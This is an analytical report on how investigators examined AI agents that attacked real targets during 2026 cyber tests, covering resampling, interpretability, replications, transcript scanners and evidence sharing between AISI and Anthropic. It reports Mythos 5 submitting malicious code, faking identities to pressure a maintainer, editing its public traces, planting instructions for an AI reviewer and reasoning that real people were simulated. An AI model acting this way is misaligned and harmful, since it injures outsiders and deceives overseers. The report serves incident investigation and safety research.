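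The July explanation was partly right, though. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those restarts, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Mythos 5 seems to have changed its behavior when it was certain the host was real, but not when it only had strong evidence.

Resampling also undercut July's most encouraging finding, that the research model had stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts. The original transcript recorded just one of many possible outcomes, which happened to be a good one.

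A different experiment suggested that the models tended to continue whatever they were already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

Edited transcripts are still artificial. The inserted line may not closely resemble what the real system would have produced, and in longer restarts another Claude model invents the tool results. The restarted model also has all the earlier misconduct in its transcript and may continue partly for that reason. Anthropic used language models to classify the outcomes and couldn't check every label by hand, so it trusts the differences between conditions more than the rate in any one condition.

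### A resampling experiment with 100 restarts

In this invented example, an agent under test finds a company's login page, guesses a password and breaks in. Investigators restart the model 50 times from just before the guess, and it attacks in 40 of those runs. They then add a notice to the login page saying that outside testing is forbidden. In 50 new restarts, the model attacks 15 times.

The attack rate falls from 40/50 = 0.80 to 15/50 = 0.30, a difference of 0.50. Some of that could be luck, because the model's output is partly random. The standard error of the difference is

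√(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) = √0.0074 ≈ 0.086

For a 95% interval, the investigators multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives about 0.17. The interval is therefore 0.50 ± 0.17, or 0.33 to 0.67, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. With the same rates but only ten restarts in each group, the interval would be 0.50 ± 0.38, which is too wide to show whether the notice had a small effect or a huge one.

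The interval covers only the randomness of sampling. A careful investigator would also try an irrelevant notice of the same length, in case any new text on the page distracts the model. The result applies only to this moment in this run, and the model might ignore the same notice in a different task.

Now suppose the investigators' transcript has summaries in place of the model's reasoning. Before the attack, the model had written 400 words about whether the page belonged to its target, and had decided that the list of targets in its instructions must be incomplete. The summary reads, "Considered the login page and decided to proceed." A language model's next action depends on all the text before it, so restarting the model from the summary puts it in a different situation from the one it was in before the attack.

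The model might then attack in 25 of 50 restarts before anyone edits the page. The investigators could still add the notice and measure its effect, but only on a model that had read the summary. They couldn't assume the effect was the same in the real run.

Two of Anthropic's results suggest that the error could be large. In the first, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, with a statement written by Anthropic at the start of its reasoning. A neutral statement raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, and a statement that the environment was real raised it to 100%. The second result involves compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation. After the second of two compactions in the PyPI run, the share of answers acknowledging real-world harm rose from nearly zero to about 40%, although nothing outside the model's context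 had changed.

If someone has summarised the tool results too, the login page may be missing altogether, and the investigators will have nothing to edit.

An institute that kept the encrypted copies of the reasoning might get around part of this by returning them to the developer's API with an edited tool result, if the API still accepted them and still offered the same model. But the institute couldn't edit the reasoning, or read it to decide which evidence was worth changing.

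### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They need the model's weights and the exact text of the run. With both, they can recompute the activations afterwards, so nobody has to save them during the test.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of description, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though the model's own text expressed no doubt. Using the template lens, Anthropic also found slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" in such passages than in comparable ones.

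These results could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But autoencoders can produce false output, and the template lens only scores single words. Some descriptions also had an innocent reading. When a model is writing an argument that its situation is simulated, "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate description of the text. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence that only supports what the other methods found. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

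### Replaying the scenario from the start

In a simulated replication, researchers build a similar task and run the model through it from the beginning, usually with another model simulating the outside world. They need the task instructions, the list of tools, a good account of what happened and access to the model, but not the model's original reasoning. An institute can therefore do this without the developer's help as long as the model remains available.

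Anthropic built a faulty capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Such rates are better evidence of a model's general tendencies than a handful of real incidents.

The rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the model that simulates the outside world also tries to provoke it. The tested models can also correctly conclude that they are in a simulation, which is a more awkward problem. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first stated that the environment was fake, so a developer could argue that it would have behaved properly in a real one.

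AISI's researchers found reason to doubt that defence, at least for Mythos 5. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replications of the UK test, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test.

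### Tracing the cause in training

The remaining method, which only the developer can use, is to look for whatever taught the model to behave this way. Anthropic searched its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Most of these attempts involved operating a computer through its screen. The websites really were fake, and in some cases a flaw made the intended solution impossible.

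This seems a plausible origin of what happened on PyPI, but the behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training. If the rewards had encouraged it, the rate should have risen. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Anthropic learned more from an experiment. It had left some "alignment environments" out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. These are tasks with a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure rather than trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic took a saved version from midway through training and trained a copy of it with more of these environments. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The company now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

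The experiment required the training tasks, the intermediate version of the model and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. It shows that different training would have reduced the fault, which matters most for the next model, but not what caused the fault.

Even complete records may not show why a model failed. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could conclude only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log the changes to training data, methods and surrounding software for each version, so that investigators at least know which changes might have caused a failure.

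### Whether it happened elsewhere

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analyzing one incident from searching for patterns across many, and describes both as still at an early stage in AI safety. Searching for patterns depends more on knowing where all the transcripts are than on clever methods.

Anthropic's July review overlooked the fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review.

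The fourth case also shows why an investigator needs the harness configuration. The model, an early version of Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to stop didn't work because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to stop seven more times during the run. Between those attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, found a password there, took over the system and read one person's private information. Anyone who read only the list of attacks would miss that the model had repeatedly tried to quit.

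Anthropic afterwards scanned 481 million transcripts. These included reinforcement learning tasks, logs from subagents (agents started by other agents), many tests unrelated to hacking, and the work of its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities. The first pass looked for signs such as public network addresses and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) to Claude. The scan found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

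The scan found all four known cases, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The scan is good evidence that there was no large group of similar incidents in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about harm that left no public address in the log.

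The scan also could not cover tests whose transcripts Anthropic didn't hold. If a developer and a government institute each test a model and it misbehaves in the same way both times, each will find only its own case unless they share their findings.

### Tools for reading transcripts at scale

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts of that length, so institutes have built software to help. AISI and Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout to analyse transcripts of AI agents. It applies "scanners", small programs that read part of a transcript and return a result that is easy to count.

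According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner can search for a fixed pattern or use a language model to judge what a transcript shows. Scout can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, handles compacted conversations, and accepts logs from other software as well as Inspect. An investigator could use a pattern scanner to find every public network address, then use a language model to judge whether the agent had attacked the system at that address. Anthropic's wider scan works roughly this way.

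The ready-made scanners look for more routine problems: refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model has recognised a test. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes similar AI-based tools, which the American institute has used to find cheating in its own evaluations.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps:

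1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Gather the transcripts into a structured database.
3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs that a scanner could find.
5. Design the scanner, including which parts of the transcript it will read.
6. Check a sample of its results against human judgements.
7. Use the results, either to fix a problem or for further analysis.

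Anthropic's July search failed at the gathering stage, and a scanner can't flag a transcript that nobody has loaded. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation shows that a scanner's results depend heavily on which parts of a transcript it reads. Because of that error, the sample for human checking should also include transcripts in which the model wrongly argues that it is doing no harm. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, AISI suggests using several human judges.

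After a scanner flags a suspicious run, an evaluator still has to work out what happened. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, another open-source tool, for large-scale tests of agents. AISI says it helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking the transcript would be especially useful after a compaction, when the model's own summary may describe real people as simulated. But if the log contains only a summary of the model's reasoning, evaluators will be checking their interpretation against a summary that is itself an interpretation.

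## What happened to the evidence when models attacked real targets in a UK test?

AISI kept the transcripts from its July 2026 cyber test and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the first alert. It had weaker evidence of what the agents left on other people's systems and of the models' reasoning, some of which it apparently received only as a summary. Anthropic published its assessment of the test 87 days after the alert. Anthropic had taken about 47 days over the break-ins during its own tests, for which it already held the records. Who held the records may explain only a little of that difference.

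### The test and the alert

AISI was comparing a new test range with one it already used. Seven models made 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data on these ranges. In 10 attempts, an agent took action on the live internet that was outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
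| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one long attack by Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried permitted methods first and, when those failed, turned to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

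The runs were less independent than they appear in the table, because the agents shared the open internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore not represent nine separate decisions to leave the test, and an investigator who read only one transcript might not understand where the agent got an account.

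The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code submission. AISI then began treating it as a security incident, halted every related test and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

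The discovery was partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and Tor traffic is conspicuous. AISI monitored its network in general but did not monitor the agents as they worked. If the agent had found a less noticeable route, evidence would have kept accumulating in transcripts that nobody was reading yet.

### What AISI saved

Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, calls this a quarantine. AISI's August announcement doesn't mention copies of disks or memory, though a security team would normally make some after declaring an incident.

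The alert may have come too late to save some machines. If a run ended before 28 July, Inspect's automatic clean-up could have removed its machine, unless AISI had turned that feature off. The worst run might be one of these, because it ended on its own. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 reached its token limit, while Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the run timed out.

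Järviniemi and colleagues published an edited version of the summary that Mythos 5 was working from when it attacked. The summary mentions scripts, saved browser sessions, web-server logs and a packet capture (a recording of network traffic). The agent had made these files to check whether anyone had taken its bait. The transcript includes the files' names and whatever the agent chose to print from them, but the files themselves existed only on the test machine, so its disk would be worth having.

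Other evidence was on GitHub, where the agent could change it. After someone challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who visited the page afterwards would have seen the edited version and needed the transcript or GitHub's own records to find the original.

AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind, before AISI went public on 4 August. They had good reason to, since the material included malicious code, but this also erased the public record of what real people had seen. AISI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had made copies first. GitHub probably has some internal record, which it controls.

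Strangers held smaller pieces of the evidence. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent also sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service. AISI contacted the people and organisations affected, but it had no evident power to make them keep the evidence.

Some of the task prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and only AISI had the information needed to recognise this. Anthropic's servers received the same prompts, but nobody could spot the mistake without knowing how the range was laid out. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with these faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the prohibited route anyway. These 10 runs are a different set from the 10 with unsanctioned actions on the internet. The faulty prompts don't explain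 all the unsanctioned behaviour, because AISI also found it in some runs with correct instructions.

### Searching the transcripts

Over the following hours and days, AISI went through all the runs with automated scanners and expert readers. It published its first account a week after the alert. It then began searching older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. By the time of iTnews' report, it had scanned roughly 40,000 of them, averaging about 100 messages each.

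No developer could have done this search for AISI. Under 30-day retention, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have deleted most of their copies of the older conversations, and neither company would have had the other's conversations.

The search was limited too, because a scanner can miss anything an agent did without writing about it. For a test from 2025, for example, AISI would probably no longer have a machine to check. AISI was still auditing past tests when it published its August report, so it could not yet say whether earlier agents had done the same thing.

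### What AISI could see of the reasoning

At least part of the reasoning in AISI's log of the worst run was a summary. This came to light because the summarised reasoning at one point contained a refusal to continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think it came from the summariser and not from Mythos 5.

A reader who didn't know this could take a refusal in the summary as a sign that Mythos 5 had second thoughts, because the summary appears in the log where the model's reasoning would normally be. If AISI's explanation is right, the summariser had declined to describe the reasoning, so the log contained no readable account of what Mythos 5 was thinking at that step.

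When AISI later recreated the incident in simulations with summarised reasoning, refusal text also appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. A summariser is presumably most likely to refuse when the reasoning concerns an attack, so the missing steps may be the ones an investigator most needs to read.

AISI probably never obtained the raw reasoning for at least the part of the July run that contains the refusal text. Although it had access to full reasoning for its October experiments, it still describes its explanation of that text as an interpretation. Someone with the raw reasoning from that step could read it and know. The excerpts of full reasoning in AISI's October report also come from the later simulations.

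Anthropic had a fair chance of preserving the evidence. If its 30-day rule covered AISI's account, the requests from the test would have stayed on its servers until at least 24 to 27 August. On 4 August, AISI wrote that it would continue to work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, so Anthropic knew about the attack at least 20 days before the first request would have been due for deletion. Its rules allow it to keep data longer for a safety investigation.

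AISI's own log might offer another way to recover the reasoning. If the log included the encrypted copies that Anthropic's API returns, Anthropic could presumably decrypt them once it had the transcript, even if it had deleted its own records. Järviniemi and colleagues don't mention either method.

### How the transcripts reached Anthropic

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts, and that a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. The limit applied to staff at both organisations, so they were apparently worried about the material itself and not only about each other. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced names, account details, passwords and network addresses with placeholders in the excerpts they published, which gives some idea of what the full transcripts contain.

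All the results are based on the unredacted version. Redaction would have removed some of the details about the maintainer that the model was reasoning about.

AISI's report doesn't give the date of the agreement or of the transfer. Anthropic's public statements narrow it down only a little.

| Date (2026) | Days after the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | −3 | The unsanctioned activity begins |
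| 28 July | 0 | AISI's monitoring raises the alert; AISI ends the runs and isolates machines |
| 4 August | 7 | AISI publishes its incident report |
| 24–27 August | 27–30 | Anthropic's 30-day minimum for the test's API requests ends, if the rule applied |
| 31 August | 34 | Anthropic says it is analysing AISI's incident and its own in depth |
| 9 September | 43 | Anthropic publishes its assessment of its own incidents and says it plans to assess AISI's transcripts |
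| 23 October | 87 | AISI and Anthropic publish their investigations of the AISI incident |

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it was "conducting an in-depth analysis of both incidents", but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, still described an assessment of AISI's transcripts as a plan. Anthropic may have started with the security side of the incident, or with its own API records, before its alignment researchers turned to the transcripts. Either way, the files could have arrived at almost any time between late July and some point after 9 September.

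After the exchange, each organisation still lacked information that the other had. AISI had no detailed information on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for a cause in the model's training "relatively indirect". Anthropic could look at its training records, but AISI had built the range and held the test machines. Anthropic would have had to rely on what AISI told it to judge whether something on the network really pointed to the maintainer.

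### OpenAI's part

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. AISI's October report set that run aside to focus on the worst behaviour, which was Mythos 5's. Its simulations did include Sol, with full reasoning, so they give a picture of how the model tends to behave, but they don't explain why it acted as it did in July.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe terms for sharing transcripts with Anthropic but none for sharing them with OpenAI. OpenAI may have had a separate arrangement, or may have needed less. Under its usual retention terms, OpenAI would have deleted its own copy of the Sol run by 27 August unless it put a hold on that copy or already had other terms with AISI.

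According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later described the AISI incident as separate from the one in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's public notices on three incidents other than AISI's test, including Hugging Face and the German wiki. They also cite nine more misalignment reports without naming their subjects.

Two actions in one run may not have seemed enough to justify a separate public inquiry, but the lack of a detailed account of the Sol run leaves a gap in the evidence. AISI used the same ranges and open internet for both developers' models, so such an account could help show how much of the behaviour came from the test and how much from Mythos 5.

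### How AISI recreated the attack

AISI's October investigation concerned alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it misunderstood its situation.

They took the transcript of the worst run up to where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They condensed it into a summary with the same compaction process AISI used in the original test, then restarted the model from that summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's tool calls, basing them on the original transcript where possible. Compaction discards the earlier reasoning anyway, so gaps in the raw reasoning probably matter less here than they would in a restart from the full transcript.

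The researchers wrote 16 clarifications that they could add to the summary. One was that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others were that only a coincidence of keywords linked the project to the test, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. They tested each of ten models with 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and ran each level 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model.

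Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. When it was asked directly, about four were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model had evidently taken in the information, but this did not visibly change what it did.

The testers then told the model outright, in a new section of the summary, that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so the model may have given it less weight than it deserved. Even so, 12% is a high failure rate for a plain prohibition.

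If anything, the experiment's conditions were more favorable to the maintainer than those of the real test. In July, Mythos 5 read a summary whose misleading words for real people encouraged its mistake. The researchers replaced those words with neutral terms in every version of the summary, including the one with no clarifications.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the replies. In 90% of its replies, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the examiners. But many human programmers have such a file because they use Claude to write code. In 12% of replies, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

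Another argument, which appeared in 86% of Mythos 5's replies, was that the maintainer must be inside the exercise because computers on the test network had looked up GitHub and other common services. AISI rejected this because the shared record of lookups didn't show that the maintainer had made any of them. An outsider could see that the argument was weak, but AISI knew the range and could also check what its own machines were doing.

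Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". Ordinary confusion doesn't easily explain the pattern, since a confused model should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. But Tech Times UK notes that AISI couldn't establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified what the model was already doing.

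### What Anthropic did with nine transcripts

Anthropic studied the nine Mythos 5 runs that contained unsanctioned actions, one of them in depth. In its replays of the main attack, the model stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages, according to Tech Times UK. When the researchers added evidence that the targets were real people, the model stopped in 5%.

AISI's finding that Mythos 5 never stopped is compatible with this result, though it looks stronger. If the true rate of stopping were 5%, 25 runs would contain no stops about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). The two teams used different methods and reached nearly the same result, so it is unlikely that either result came from a quirk of one team's simulation.

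However, Järviniemi and colleagues write that they worked closely with Anthropic and that the two teams shared and discussed their findings. Both teams also started from the same AISI transcript, so if it was missing something important, both could have made the same mistake.

XenoSpectrum, a second reader, reports that in six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. It also reports that in five of the eight, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would influence the review. AISI had written in August that no agent tried to attack its systems. Both accounts can be true if the computer was part of the exercise, but readers can't check whether it was without the transcripts.

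The 34 Mythos 5 runs without unsanctioned actions would be useful for comparison because they used the same model on the same ranges as the runs with such actions. An investigator could look for where the two groups began to differ. AISI held all of them and could make this comparison whether or not Anthropic had copies.

Anthropic judged the main attack about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during the company's own tests. XenoSpectrum adds that the model strayed somewhat less from its task in AISI's test, because it had tried the permitted methods first.

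### Why the newer models behaved better

AISI's larger experiment used 100 simulated cyber challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table's last column gives the main reason found in the model's reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
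| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% represents a single run. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers are not convinced, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were taking an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Anthropic models gave that answer much more often.

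A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave worse when it doesn't detect one. AISI therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at detecting tests. The table offers some support for Anthropic's view, since the newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping. But a model might also give those reasons if it detected that researchers were reading its reasoning.

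The improvement looks less secure in a harder test, where AISI started the models from the summary of an attack already in progress. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm a real person. Of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. After reading its transcripts, the researchers think this may be partly because it was more suspicious of being tested.

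GPT-5.5's results suggest that low scores can be misleading. It never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges, where it held back mainly because of practical obstacles. In the restarted attack, where an earlier agent had already obtained a working GitHub account, it frequently attacked. Its low score was probably due more to the obstacles than to restraint.

In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the recreated incident. Its attacks in the 100 challenges still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

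To settle this dispute, researchers would have to make the tests harder to recognise, which AISI is working on, or separate the effect of training from the effect of suspicion. Longer transcripts or better redaction terms wouldn't be enough. A developer could try to separate the two effects by training two versions of a model that differ only in their alignment tasks and comparing them in tests that neither version recognises. AISI can't do that without Anthropic's weights and training data.

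### Eighty-seven days and forty-seven days

The 87 days run from AISI's alert on 28 July to Anthropic's assessment on 23 October. The 47 days run from 24 July, by which time Anthropic had found the first three incidents in its own tests, to its assessment of them on 9 September. The evidence that split custody caused the 40-day difference is poor.

The main objection to blaming the delay on log access is AISI's own timing. AISI had held the transcripts since July, but it also took until 23 October to publish its alignment investigation. If log access were the main cause, AISI should have finished well before Anthropic. AISI did depend on Anthropic for models and full reasoning, which could have slowed its work, but its report describes no such delay.

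Anthropic may also have done the two jobs one after the other. On 9 September, when it published the assessment of its own incidents, it still described the work on AISI's transcripts as a plan. 23 October was 44 days later, slightly less time than the first assessment took. If so, researchers left AISI's transcripts for much of the summer while they did other work. But Anthropic said on 31 August that it was already analysing both incidents, which makes this less certain.

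There are several other possible causes:

- Anthropic and AISI published on the same day, so whichever team finished first may have waited for the other.
- AISI's report covers Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September and which AISI reportedly couldn't test beforehand. It could not have finished that part of the report in early September.
- Mythos 5 had deceived and pressured a real person, so lawyers probably had more to check before publication.
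- Anthropic had to correct its September assessment a day after publishing it, and may have checked the next one more carefully.
- In September and early October, the White House was asking developers to keep new models from AISI, which can't have made cooperation easier.

Negotiating terms and removing sensitive information surely took some time. Without the date Anthropic received the transcripts, nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether this took two days or six weeks.

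Both organisations gave a first account of events much faster. AISI published seven days after its alert, and Anthropic six days after finding its first three cases. Split custody had little effect at that stage because each was reporting on logs it already held.

### METR's review

AISI announced on 4 August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and that the two were still working out the scope. On 23 October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR. The review had therefore not yet taken place 87 days after the alert.

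There is a strong case for an outside reviewer, because both investigators have something at stake. AISI had given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do with it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI might therefore prefer an explanation that stresses the model's reasoning. Anthropic, which trained the model, might prefer one that stresses the test. Each has published findings that embarrass it, but readers still depend on them for almost everything they know about the transcripts. Out-Law also reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents of being publicity stunts.

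METR has worked faster elsewhere. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a short investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. A brief review of one incident may need less preparation than a full review of AISI's, and METR was also taking on Anthropic's own four incidents that autumn.

For those four, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the reviewers. AISI has published less about its terms with METR, and its October report doesn't specify whether METR will receive unredacted transcripts. Even with unredacted transcripts, METR would need Anthropic's help to examine the training of Mythos 5 or any raw reasoning that AISI never had. The agreement Anthropic announced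 in September was for investigating the company's own incidents.

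## How could developers get the evidence without weakening the test?

An institute can share the record of a failed run without handing over all its tests. In the most promising arrangement, both sides preserve their records at the first sign of trouble, and the institute then releases the failed runs to a few named researchers at the developer. An outside reviewer should be able to see both sides' records, because the mistake will sometimes be the institute's.

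### What a developer can do with a transcript

Only the developer of a closed model can examine its weights, search the training records for the cause of a failure, and correct the next version. If an institute withholds a test transcript, the people best placed to fix the model can't use it.

Anthropic's inquiry into its own cyber tests shows some practical uses for transcripts. Anthropic checked the transcripts of the break-ins against the safeguards on its public products. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. The check required both the transcripts and the classifiers. Anthropic also realised that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since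 added one to its pre-release tests.

Developers also need evidence from government tests early enough to repair a model before release. Anthropic made a repair of this kind in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, after it noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, so it threw away three days of training, restarted from an earlier version and changed the tasks.

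The institute's best reply is that a good description of an incident is often enough. By 31 August, Anthropic had built simulations that drew on AISI's July incident and on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and it thanked OpenAI for making details of that attack public. But researchers can't replay an incident from a description, because they have to restart the model from the exact text it had read. The developer therefore has a strong claim to the transcripts of the failed runs, plus a few normal ones for comparison, and a much weaker claim to everything else.

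### What an institute risks by sharing

The most serious risk is that the test ends up in the training data. A model that has trained on the transcript of a hacking challenge may solve the challenge from memory, in which case its score no longer measures skill. A model that has trained on an alignment test may learn to recognise the scenario and behave well only there.

A promise not to train on the material helps, but developers don't fully control what goes into training. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, since doing so could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. But it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this by accident. Government transcripts could end up in training data the same way. Testers can guard against this by adding a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to the transcripts.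 Developers can filter out any file that contains the string, and testers can later check whether a new model can complete it.

Withholding the transcript also protects the test less than it seems to, because the prompts have already passed through the developer's API. The institute's full log adds the test setup, the grader's verdict and perhaps staff comments on where the model went wrong. The institute can leave the grader out of what it shares and stop using the challenge afterwards, though a realistic range takes time and money to replace.

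A developer could also train a model until it passed a replay of the incident. Anthropic's pre-release testing now specifically covers its own incidents, which is sensible, but a good score on a familiar scenario is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The institute can withhold a second scenario with the same incentive to misbehave but different details, and use it to test the next model.

Developers also have a commercial interest in the verdict. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as mostly an operational failure, an account it largely withdrew in September. A developer that saw an institute's transcripts early could press the institute to adopt a similar explanation. It would have some leverage, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

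Developers can catch real mistakes, and a developer that first sees the evidence on publication day will probably object in the press. The institute could accept written comments until a fixed date, publish them beside its own findings and keep the final decision.

Some transcripts also contain secrets that have little to do with the model's failure. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A log from a capable agent may therefore contain facts about an institute's staff and systems that nobody put in the prompt.

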